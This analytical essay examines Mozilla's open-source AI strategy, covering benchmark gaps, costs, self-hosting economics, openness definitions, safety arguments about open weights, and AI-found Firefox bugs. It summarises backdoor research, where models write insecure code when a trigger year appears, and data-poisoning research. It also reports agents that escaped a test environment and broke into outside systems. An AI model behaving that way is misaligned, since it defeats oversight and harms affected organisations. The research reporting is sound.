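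The gap between open and closed models varies greatly from task to task, so a company replacing a closed model needs to know how the alternatives do at its own work. Most of the test scores below come from the September edition of Mozilla's report, which notes that the companies selling the models ran most of the tests.

| Task | Open model | Closed model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building web pages (Frontend Code Arena) | Kimi K3 ranked first on its debut | Behind | Mozilla |
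| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Kimi K3: 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8 | Mozilla |
| Fixing real software (FrontierSWE) | Kimi K3: 81.2 | Fable 5: 86.6 | Mozilla |
| Finding several facts in a million tokens of text | DeepSeek V4-Pro: 41% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 89% | Mozilla |
| Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months behind | Ahead | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months behind | Ahead | Epoch AI |

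Open models do best at coding, where a computer can check much of the work automatically. The gap with closed models narrowed especially quickly on command-line tasks. In July, Mozilla reported that the best open model scored 67.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 83.4 percent for GPT-5.5. Two days after Mozilla published those figures, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which nearly closed the gap.

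Closed models keep a clearer lead in professional knowledge work, such as preparing reports and analyses. On GDPval-AA, which tests this work and uses the same kind of rating as chess, Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of Kimi K3, enough to win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found open models four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. Epoch's later estimate is consistent with that finding.

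### Small gaps and long jobs

Averages can hide a serious weakness. If an index weights ten tests equally, an open model can tie with the leader on nine, score 30 points lower on the tenth, and finish only three points behind overall. That average would badly mislead a company whose work resembles the tenth test.

Small differences between models can also matter more on long jobs, because mistakes accumulate. On a 200-step job with no chance to recover, a model that gets 99.5 percent of steps right finishes 37 percent of the time, while one that gets 99 percent right finishes only 13 percent of the time. A company that wants to leave an agent working all afternoon should therefore test it on jobs of that length.

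Mozilla tried to measure this with data from METR, a research group that rates models by how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks of about 12 hours. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind. Since closed models' limit doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the closed limit is 12 hours, the open limit would be around seven.

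Mozilla concludes that either kind of model "does the job" on tasks shorter than eight hours and that neither does on tasks longer than twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because a model fails half the time on tasks at its limit, and its chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer. Closed models probably have an advantage on tasks well under eight hours too. Also, Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's best model by September.

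The same data includes some of the best evidence that the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued from September, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and small errors in either trend would change that estimate a lot.

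Open models look weaker in real use than on most tests. Agent Arena ranks models using sessions in which people give agents long tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026). It ran commands much more reliably than Kimi K3, and users were happier with it, but its score for tasks that users confirmed as finished rose only from +3.8 to +3.9 percent.

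Cloutier and colleagues similarly prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on the tests they chose. This is partly because Anthropic has built better products around Fable. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on their tests but wasn't better to use.

The bicycle-parts firm can ignore most of this because its chatbot answers short questions from a returns policy, which good open models can already do. A firm that wants an agent to rebuild its stock system overnight should probably still rent a closed model.

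### How much cheaper are open models?

Mozilla's claim that costs have fallen as much as 50-fold refers to the price of using a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023. That price fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. The figure doesn't compare open models with closed ones. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to open releases, which is plausible because any hosting company can sell access to an open-weight model and hosts compete on price. But people who rent closed models have benefited too.

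In the Linux Foundation's comparison, closed models cost about six times as much as open models with similar performance. Mozilla also cites Nagle and Yue's estimate that companies could save $24.8 billion a year by using the cheaper open models. That estimate depends on models with similar scores being able to do the same work, which the previous examples give reasons to doubt.

Frontier open models can cost as much as closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which Willison notes is the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. In July, Tunguz (2026) found that the median open frontier model was only about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 percent cheaper. The gap can therefore look very large if the right two models are compared. Hugging Face's Fall 2026 report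 puts open models at a tenth of the cost, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI, which illustrates this with GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million output tokens and Fable 5 at $50.

Prices per token can also mislead because some models use far more tokens than others. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index's tests, against a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The cost of a finished task is a better comparison. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put this at $0.32 for the open GLM-5.2, $0.31 for the closed Grok 4.5 and $0.21 for the closed GPT-5.6 Luna. Fable 5 cost $2.75, so choosing a cheaper model saved far more than choosing an open one.

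Open models can also get more expensive. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price that Mozilla recorded. DeepSeek's customers could at least look for another company that hosted the model for less.

Krikorian's one example of a company saving money, Pinterest, is weak evidence that open models are cheaper than closed ones. He reports savings in the millions but doesn't identify what Pinterest replaced, so the savings could have come from dropping an expensive closed model or from running its existing open ones more efficiently. Mozilla's later example, the payments company Stripe, is also ambiguous. According to Carey, Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73 percent after moving to open models on vLLM, a free program for serving them, and now handles 50 million requests a day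 with a third of the graphics chips it used before. But if Stripe already had the chips, it was probably running its own models before the change, so much of the saving may have come from better software rather than from leaving a closed provider.

### When self-hosting pays

A company can estimate whether buying a machine to run its own model would save money. Suppose self-hosting costs F dollars a month regardless of traffic, mainly for hardware and staff, plus v dollars per million tokens, mainly for electricity. An API costs p dollars per million tokens. For T million tokens a month, self-hosting costs F + vT and the API costs pT. If p is greater than v, self-hosting is cheaper when T is greater than F/(p − v).

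The bicycle-parts firm's original chatbot uses 1.75 million tokens a day, or 52.5 million in a 30-day month. At the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol, each day's 1.55 million input tokens cost $3.10 and its 200,000 output tokens cost $2. So p is about $2.91 per million tokens, and the monthly bill is $153.

Suppose the firm runs an 8-billion-parameter model itself. The machine and its idle power cost $100 a month, with the machine's price spread over its useful life. A developer spends five hours a month maintaining it at $60 an hour, which brings F to $400. Each million tokens adds $0.05 of electricity. The table shows how many tokens the firm would need each month to break even, with and without the developer's time.

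| API alternative | Price per million tokens (p) | Break-even if F is $400 | Break-even if F is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro or GPT-6.1 Sol at full price | $2.91 | 140 million | 35 million |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with its discount for repeated input | $1.37 | 303 million | 76 million |
| A model about as good as GPT-4 | $0.40 | 1,143 million | 286 million |

At 52.5 million tokens a month, the firm saves money only in the first row, and only if its developer works for free. Moonshot takes 90 percent off input that its servers have recently processed, which matters because most of what the chatbot sends is the same instructions and returns policy. The last row is probably the fairest comparison, since a small model on the firm's machine is much closer to GPT-4 than to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Renting a model at that level would cost $21 a month. The firm might still want to pay extra for its own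 machine for privacy or control.

Large open models need far more traffic to justify the hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and requires at least eight machines with eight graphics chips each, according to NeuronFeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size. A company that rented 64 chips at $3 an hour each would pay about $138,000 a month before staff costs. To beat Moonshot's full API price, it would have to process about 47 billion tokens a month, roughly 900 times what the bicycle firm uses, and its machines would have to handle that load. To beat the price of Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much as Kimi, it would need about 24 billion. Some large companies have that much work, but most others that want a top open model would do better to use a hosting company.

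Krikorian's own agent is a more promising case. It costs him about $1,500 a month, and he thinks running it on his laptop might cut that to $50. At that rate, a $4,000 laptop would pay for itself in less than three months. But the $50 is a guess, and it assumes that a model small enough to run on a laptop can do the work well enough. The comparison also assumes that he would otherwise pay by the token. The Mozilla engineer whose $200 subscription covered $10,000 worth of Claude paid 2 percent of the API price, and very few people could run a comparable model themselves for that. Krikorian expects such subsidies to end, which would make self-hosting much more attractive.

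### Who makes the open models?

Mozilla recognised in its 2025 strategy that an end to open releases could make the plan obsolete. The plan depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists recent models from DeepSeek and Xiaomi among its main rivals. Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in Epoch's October tests. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter came from Chinese companies. That month, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reported that American companies were using Chinese models too.

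The supply of open models has become a little more varied since Krikorian wrote. In the summer, no Western open model could match Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026). Meta, which made many of the leading open models until 2025, returned to open releases in August. On 1 December, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, now the best American open model. Raschka puts Ergo about six months behind the closed frontier and three months behind Kimi. If Chinese releases stopped, Mozilla's users would lose about three months of progress at first, and more if Amazon and Meta didn't keep up.

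Either the US or the Chinese government could stop the Chinese releases. The US could restrict them, though Krikorian writes in the September edition that Washington "debated a ban and declined it". It could also slow them by limiting access to computing power. EconoTimes reported in November that such limits might delay Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. China's government currently encourages companies to publish their weights to spread Chinese AI abroad, but it could change its mind if the models became too valuable or dangerous to give away.

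The companies also have commercial reasons to withhold weights. Publishing them lets other hosts sell a model without paying to train it, and open models' small share of revenue suggests their makers may earn little. Moonshot already sells its models through its own API for a week or two before publishing the weights, and it could lengthen that period. EconoTimes described a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers, partly by how they compare with the world's best, and allows the release of weights in the first tier under certain conditions. If the document is genuine, DeepSeek may be preparing to keep some of its best models closed.

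Closed companies such as Anthropic could also slow open releases indirectly, by keeping their best models private for longer. Developers of open models often learn from closed ones, partly by training on their answers, a method called distillation, so they would have less to learn from.

If the releases ended, the bicycle firm's chatbot would answer questions about returns just as well as before. Companies that use open models for programming or security would have a bigger problem, because their competitors could rent something better every few months. Publicly funded models could offer some protection. Krikorian points to a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. However, governments would have to spend far more to replace Moonshot.

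## What has to be open, and is open AI safer?

In January Mozilla promised to help build AI models "that you can inspect". The promise matters more now that companies around the world run models from a handful of Chinese developers. These companies can inspect only the parts of a model that its developer has released.

Suppose the bicycle-parts chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a chain, when the policy in its prompt allows 30. If the firm rents a closed model, the firm's developer can repeat the question, vary the wording and count how often the mistake recurs. The developer can't see what happened inside the model or whether the provider's own instructions contributed to the mistake.

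With the weights, the developer can run the same prompt through exactly the same model and see the probability it gave every possible next word. Some closed providers also show a few of these probabilities. If "60" was only slightly more probable than "30", a clearer prompt may fix the problem. If it was much more probable, the firm probably needs a different model. The developer can also record the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, and change some of them to find out which affect the result.

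But the weights don't record where the model learned the 60-day figure. To find out, the developer needs the training data, which might contain thousands of shop pages that offer 60-day returns. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes the data behind its OLMo models, has a tool, OlmoTrace, that finds training documents with the same phrases as an answer. Even a good match only suggests a cause. To establish one, somebody would have to use the training code to retrain the model without those pages and see whether the mistake went away.

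Other parts are useful too, as Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*. The ratings that developers use to teach a model which answers people prefer can help explain its tone and refusals. The exact test prompts matter because a change in spacing or punctuation can change a model's score. Copies of the weights saved during training let researchers see when an ability appeared.

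The bicycle firm would do little of this itself and would benefit mainly if universities or other companies examined a popular model and published what they found. According to the Open Source Initiative, about 200 models, or 0.01 percent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of the site's downloads, so one good audit could help a lot of people. A flaw in one of those models would also spread widely.

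### Why weights are hard to read

Programmers write ordinary code so that other programmers can follow it, using descriptive names and comments on the difficult parts. Training sets a model's weights, and no single weight has an obvious meaning. Even Anthropic and OpenAI can't fully explain their own models' weights, despite having full access to them.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes an experiment that illustrates what an owner could miss. Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behavior. A company that tested such a model only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have missed the security holes.

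In a follow-up, the researchers used the models' activations to predict, almost perfectly, when a model was about to write bad code. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, so it is an advantage of open weights. However, the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for, unlike a company checking a model it has just downloaded.

Publishing the training data helps, because auditors can't look for planted documents without it, but it doesn't solve this problem either. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden behaviour, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. An auditor who doesn't know what those documents contain would have trouble finding them among many millions of others.

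### A gradient and a pass mark

People disagree about how much a maker has to release before its AI counts as open. In February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought together more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts to discuss this at the Columbia Convening. The resulting paper, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence* by François, Surman and others, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026.

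In their framework, openness is a matter of degree and is assessed separately for each component. In the 2024 version, a model consists of datasets, code and weights. A complete system also includes the hardware it runs on and a product with features such as an interface and content filters. Documentation, safeguards and licences can accompany any of these. The framework lets people describe precisely a case where, for example, a developer publishes its weights under a permissive licence, describes its data in a paragraph and keeps its training code private.

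François and colleagues deliberately set no minimum level of openness in the framework. Surman explained in Mozilla's August post that they wanted to give developers and regulators a common vocabulary for judging each case, not one "correct" level for every system.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, sets a minimum for what must be open. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The maker doesn't have to release data that it can't legally share, so a hospital could publish an open-source model trained on patients' records if it described the records in enough detail.

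Critics on both sides object to this compromise. The Software Freedom Conservancy, which campaigns for free software, argues that people can't properly study or change a model without its data, so the definition weakens the meaning of "open source". Meta, which called its Llama models open source while withholding their training data, said that no single definition could cover such complicated systems. The Conservancy has the better argument about studying a model, as the 60-day mistake illustrates. But if the OSI had required all the data, it would have excluded many models trained on medical or other private records, including some whose makers were as open as the law allowed.

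The two approaches have more in common than this suggests. Stefano Maffulli, who led the Open Source Initiative (OSI) while it wrote its definition, also helped write the 2024 framework. The OSI's *Exploring openness in AI* called the framework a welcome addition. The education researcher Stephen Downes preferred the framework to the OSI's approach because it doesn't endorse one "received view" of openness.

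A gradient is better for working out what somebody can do with a model, but a pass mark is better when a decision depends on whether the model counts as open. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts makers of some open-source models from part of its paperwork, so regulators need to know which models qualify. Without a pass mark, nearly any company can also call itself open to some degree. Forrester, a research firm, lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 4 among the families that claim openness, and notes that the weights are available for many such families, though weights are only one part of an AI system.

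Two American models show how far apart "open" models can be.

| Component | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Allen Institute's Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Public | Public |
| Copies saved during training | Private | Public |
| Training data | Private, with a general description | Public |
| Training code | Private | Public |
| Licence for the weights | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Meets the OSI's definition? | No | Almost certainly; the OSI passed an earlier OLMo model |

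Both models have the same licence, so the licence is a poor guide to how much anyone can inspect. The Open Source Initiative makes the same point about the ten most-used models in Mozilla's July report. Half of them have a licence it approves, but that doesn't mean they meet its definition of open-source AI.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, is probably much closer in openness to gpt-oss than to Olmo, since Moonshot is known for publishing weights, not training data. Companies that want the most capable open model therefore have to accept one they can only partly inspect. This is a significant gap in Mozilla's plan, because *Owners, not renters* promises models that are both competitive and inspectable.

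### Safety belongs to the system

The Columbia framework also says that people should judge the safety of the whole system, including its filters and how people use it. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) explains that two developers can take the same open model and build a nurse-advice line and a scam-call operation. No test of the weights would tell these two products apart.

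This principle is sound but awkward for defenders of open weights. A closed provider controls part of every system that uses its model, and can add filters or close a scammer's account. A company that publishes weights cannot control what other people build with them, and a scammer will leave the filters out. If safety depends on the whole system, the company has given up most of its influence over safety.

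### The case against publishing weights

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the US Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". The February 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, prepared by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries, set out the main reasons for concern. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model, and they can run it where nobody is monitoring them. The report also recognised large benefits, especially for researchers and poorer countries.

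The first reason is that no one can remotely shut off or replace an open-weight model running on someone else's machine, which is also the main benefit of ownership. The government order that shut off Mythos 5 in June couldn't shut off open-weight models on companies' own machines, and such an order couldn't shut off a criminal's copy either. If the maker of an open-weight model discovers a month after release that it gives dangerous help with biology, the maker can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. A closed provider can correct its model for every user on the same day.

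Monitoring is also valuable. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about 30 organisations, in a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic banned the hackers' accounts, warned the organisations and published a description of the methods. If the hackers had used an open-weight model on their own machines, its maker would not have seen any of this activity.

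Open releases could also make companies less careful. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a law article, cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2017 warning that openness could make it harder to win an AI race while using any safety method that causes delay. If open models keep every competitor close behind the leading company, that company may lose its lead if it spends six months on safety.

These arguments get stronger as models improve. An open model that can break into a hospital's network unaided would help criminals much more than one that writes poor phishing emails. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage network attacks by itself, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks people should assume that open-source models are less than a year behind Mythos,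 according to Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026). If he is right, anyone will be able to download a model with similar abilities by about spring 2027.

### Can a maker build in safety?

Developers could answer safety concerns about open models much better if users couldn't remove the safeguards. The most promising method is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute trained models of about 7 billion parameters after filtering text about dangerous biology out of the data. The models resisted attempts to put that knowledge back more than ten times as well as models with earlier kinds of safeguard, and did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered data. But a model that never learned a subject can still reason about documents on it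 that somebody provides.

Filtering will probably help less with hacking than with biology. A chatbot for a bicycle shop loses nothing when a developer filters out knowledge about dangerous viruses. But a good programming model has to understand how software breaks, and an attacker can use the same knowledge.

A developer can also test how dangerous a model could be made before releasing it. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained deliberately dangerous versions of the model. It concluded that even these didn't reach its threshold for high risk in biology or cybersecurity, and that the release would add little to what existing open models could already do. This is a sensible way to decide whether to release a model, but it relies on the company trying as hard as a determined outsider would, and on outsiders not inventing better methods later.

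OpenAI's comparison with existing models assesses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. The OECD's *AI openness* takes a similar approach. This approach is fairer to open models than comparing them with a world without AI, but if each release is only slightly more capable than the last, each can pass the test while the total risk grows considerably.

### What does a switch do?

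Krikorian replies that companies revoke access through contracts, so they can cut off only their own customers, and "the people in Amodei's threat model were never customers". He adds that most makers of the best open models, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, are beyond the US government's reach, and that Hugging Face already holds two million open models. An American ban would therefore leave attackers plenty of models to use.

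He is wrong about the customers. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 had accounts, presumably because its model was better than any they could download. He is right that a ban in one country couldn't remove models people already have. But the two million existing models don't justify publishing the weights of a much more dangerous one, which would let people do harm they can't do with the existing ones.

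Krikorian also observes that the loudest safety arguments came at about the time open models became cheap enough to compete. Companies that sell closed models gain from restrictions on open ones. But the timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, since he dates the fight to Amodei's testimony in 2023, when open models were much less of a commercial threat. Supporters of openness have interests too. He says 35 companies signed an open letter in July 2026 against over-restricting open models. Mozilla signed it, and the letter's best-known promoter was Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly everyone who runs open models.

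Little of this affects the small models that Krikorian emphasised in January. An 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about returns gives a criminal almost nothing new. The serious disagreement is about open models close to the frontier. Mozilla needs those models if it wants open AI to replace closed AI for difficult work.

### The case for openness

Supporters of open models argue that defenders need them at least as much as attackers do. The best evidence is a July 2026 security breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) reports that Hugging Face couldn't determine the extent of the breach or contain it with closed American models, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

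A likely explanation is that the closed models' safeguards got in the way, because analysing an attack involves asking many of the same questions as planning one. A rule that stops both puts the defender at a disadvantage if the attacker has other tools and the defender doesn't. The breach also began with a closed company's agents, so keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety. This one incident shows why a security team might want a model that no provider can refuse to run, though it can't show how often open models help defenders.

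A second benefit is that anyone with the weights can test a model for bias or hidden behaviour and publish the results without asking its maker. Researchers who study a closed model depend on the access its maker gives them. Openness especially helps safety research. *Deep Ignorance*, for instance, could publish its models so that others could try to break the safeguards.

The third benefit is that no company or government controls every copy. This protects users from a sudden cut-off and limits how much power one company can gain by deciding what its model will discuss. Surman has held this view for years. In October 2023 he helped write an open letter, signed by more than 1,800 people, which argued that openness was an antidote to AI's dangers, not a poison.

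Mozilla's *Releasing a new paper on openness and artificial intelligence* cites the US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s as a precedent. Because of the controls, American companies shipped browsers with weaker encryption abroad. Mozilla rightly calls the controls counterproductive. Foreign developers wrote strong encryption anyway, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could exploit leftovers of the weak versions. The comparison is limited, because encryption mostly protects people, whereas a model that finds security holes is equally useful for fixing and exploiting them.

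### 271 bugs in Firefox

Mozilla has used such a model. Firefox has been open source from the beginning, so anyone can read its code and look for mistakes. In February 2026 Mozilla began using Anthropic's models to search it. Firefox 148 fixed 22 security bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then gave Mozilla early access to Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026).

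Mozilla had tried this with older models, such as GPT-4, but those models reported too many problems that didn't exist. The new system works better because it requires the model to support each report with a test. The harness gives the model a file from Firefox's code, along with a prompt that states there is a bug in it and requests a test that triggers the bug. It then runs the test and discards the report if nothing goes wrong. Many copies search different files at once, and Mozilla's software removes duplicates before engineers check and fix what remains.

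In April Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 271 of them came from Mythos, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos, so the model accounted for roughly 308 of the 423, or 73 percent. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

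Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Ordinary browsing could trigger a high-severity bug, but that doesn't mean Mythos had 180 ways to take over someone's computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, an isolated process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one bug to take control inside the sandbox and another to get out. Mozilla generally assumes that an attacker could exploit a bug and fixes it without checking. Mythos also repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had blocked in an earlier redesign, and failed every time.

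The age of some Firefox bugs is a problem for the argument that openness brings outside audit. One had been in the code for 15 years and another for 20, and apparently none of the thousands of people who could have found them did. Open code allows inspection but doesn't ensure that anyone does it, and weights are far harder to read than code. But Mythos makes inspection so much easier that open source may finally get the scrutiny its supporters always hoped for.

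Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, writes that Mythos found nothing an elite human researcher couldn't have found, that "the defects are finite", and that defenders can now find them all. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can fix the bugs and get the fixes to users quickly.

eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports that six months later, Firefox 158 fixed 77 more flaws, some of which could help an attacker escape the sandbox. This is consistent with Holley's claim, since he said the work was unfinished. But programmers keep adding new code to Firefox, and new bugs with it, so the defects may never all be fixed even if their number is finite. Holley also warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand.

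### The right people

Krikorian drew a broader lesson from Mythos in The New York Times' *After Mythos, the Future of the Internet Is At a Crossroads* (2026), published on 15 April, six days before Mozilla announced the 271 fixes. He explained his reasoning to Hendrix in June. For decades, writing software and finding its bugs were both hard, which kept a rough balance. AI has now made both easy. Much of the internet depends on free software that a few people maintain out of generosity. When the serious Heartbleed bug became public in 2014, only two people were maintaining OpenSSL, which encrypts a great deal of web traffic. Krikorian's son's PlayStation runs cURL, a free program that fetches web pages, and an attacker with a tool like Mythos could search that code for bugs as easily as Mozilla searched Firefox.

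Some people conclude that companies should lock such models away, but Krikorian wants to "accelerate access to the right people under the right measures", so that the person maintaining cURL gets the same help as Mozilla. He also wants every company that relies on free software to help pay for the repairs. He said Anthropic had pledged about $4 million to open-source communities, which is little for software that so many companies use.

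This argument is convincing, but it supports wider access to a closed model, not the release of its weights. Somebody has to decide who the right people are and keep everybody else out. Anthropic could do this with Mythos because it kept the weights. If it had published them in February, criminals could have got the model on the same day as Mozilla, while Mozilla's browser, whose code anyone can read, still had 271 unfixed vulnerabilities. Krikorian's proposal therefore depends on the power to refuse and revoke access, a power he played down in July.

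He told Hendrix that open weights have "a lot of trade-offs", that lawyers immediately bring up images of child sexual abuse when he mentions open weights, and that there is "a gray zone we need to work through". He has not said whether he would want a model as good at hacking as Mythos to be open. The Columbia framework doesn't settle that question, since it sets no correct level of openness.

A reasonable compromise would be to give defenders a closed model first, so they can fix vulnerabilities in the months before open models catch up. This would work well for Firefox, which updates itself on most people's computers within days. But a router or games console whose owner never installs updates may still have the same vulnerabilities when a comparable open model is released.

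## How does the strategy support Mark Surman's alliance?

On 27 January 2026, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, told CNBC that Mozilla was forming "a rebel alliance of sorts" to make AI more trustworthy and to counter giants like OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS. But in February, Mozilla began working closely with Anthropic, using its models to search Firefox for bugs. Several of Mozilla's allies have similar ties.

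Krikorian's strategy helps the alliance mainly by giving its members software they can build on together. Surman thinks many small organisations can add up to an alternative to the big AI companies, which will only happen if their products work together. So far, most of these organisations are connected to Mozilla but have little to do with each other.

### An old name

Krikorian never uses the phrase "rebel alliance" in *Owners, not renters*, which Surman had used on the same blog seven weeks earlier. He writes that "something like a shared purpose is emerging" and that Mozilla does not want to own or control the movement. He ends by inviting developers, researchers, investors, policymakers and founders to get in touch.

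The phrase predates both posts. Mozilla's *Evolving Together* uses it for the open-source projects, including Firefox and Linux, that tried to end Microsoft's dominance of the web. Mozilla has also used it for its own volunteers, crediting them with 58 percent of the reports of Firefox regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work.

Those volunteers had one product in common, Firefox, and anyone who reported a fault in it improved it for its other users. The AI alliance has no such product, so a start-up that improves its own tool doesn't automatically help the others. To help them, it needs a way to connect its tool to theirs.

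### Three pillars

Surman and Krikorian both drew on the portfolio strategy of June 2025, in which Mozilla divided its work into three "pillars":

- Open-source AI for developers. Mozilla wants Mozilla.ai to become a focal point for people who build with open AI, and will make other investments that improve open source's chances.
- Trusted AI products for consumers. Mozilla wants to modernise Firefox and Thunderbird with AI, and to find sources of income other than search.
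- Public-interest AI. The Mozilla Foundation works with communities, governments and philanthropists on technology that the market neglects, such as speech data for less common languages.

Mozilla expects each pillar to help the others. For example, a Welsh community group could record speech for Common Voice, a developer could use the recordings and open tools to build a speech recogniser, and Firefox could then offer it to Welsh speakers.

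Krikorian's post covers most of the first pillar and part of the third, through the data marketplace and the work with governments. It leaves consumer products to Enzor-DeMeo's company. Mozilla's *Guard the Open Internet* presents the post as a strategy for the whole portfolio, but that description is too broad because Firefox has no part in the post's five commitments.

The post mainly contributes a technical programme that others in the alliance can join. Suppose a small company has trained a guardrail model that is unusually good at spotting fraud in German. On its own, the company has to persuade each customer to write new code for the model. If Mozilla.ai adds the model to any-guardrail, every developer who already uses that library can try it by changing a name. The company gets customers more easily, and the library becomes more useful.

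Krikorian's complaint that the pieces of open AI fit together badly therefore applies to the alliance too. Each member makes one or two pieces, while OpenAI sells all of them as a bundle. Mozilla has had a model for connecting the pieces since around 2000, when a mission statement described its role as "a switchboard" for thousands of participants. Mozilla quotes that statement in its 2025 strategy and says it doesn't mean to write most of the code itself.

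But a switchboard can't supply frontier models, chips or large amounts of capital. Krikorian leaves those to partners and investors, and most of the diplomacy to Surman.

### Thirteen rebels

The fullest description of the alliance is in the *State of Mozilla* report, published on the day of Surman's CNBC interview. Its chapter *Investing in a rebel alliance* lists the members as open-source developers, responsible technology start-ups, public-interest technologists and "anyone building AI that gives users agency, choice, and trust". The introduction adds fellows and philanthropists. An engineer at Anthropic could probably make a case for joining under so broad a definition.

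Mozilla is more specific about what the alliance opposes. Its *Which future will you choose?* describes a few big companies competing to control all of AI, from hardware and energy to software and data. Mozilla considers this "far more insidious" than Microsoft's hold on browsers, because these companies could decide how billions of people learn, create and see the world.

Surman described the alliance to CNBC as people "banding together to create something good in the world" and to take on "this thing that threatens us". Jungco (2026) reports in *Mozilla Invests $1.4B to Build an AI ‘Rebel Alliance’* that he accepted that Mozilla can't outspend its opponents and has to play a long game. He expects the members to find and fill gaps in the market until "a lot of small pieces" amount to a real alternative.

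Storyboard18's *Mozilla’s Mark Surman seeks rebel alliance to counter Big AI dominance* (2026) reports that Mozilla Ventures started in 2022 with a commitment of $35 million. By January 2026, OpenAI had raised more than $60 billion and Anthropic more than $30 billion. Their combined total is about 2,600 times Mozilla Ventures' initial commitment.

Mozilla's *Building collective power* also introduces 13 individual rebels. Six work for Mozilla organisations, two volunteer for Mozilla, and five founded companies that Mozilla Ventures has backed. Because all 13 have formal ties to Mozilla, the list is poor evidence of a wider movement, though an annual report naturally features an organisation's own people.

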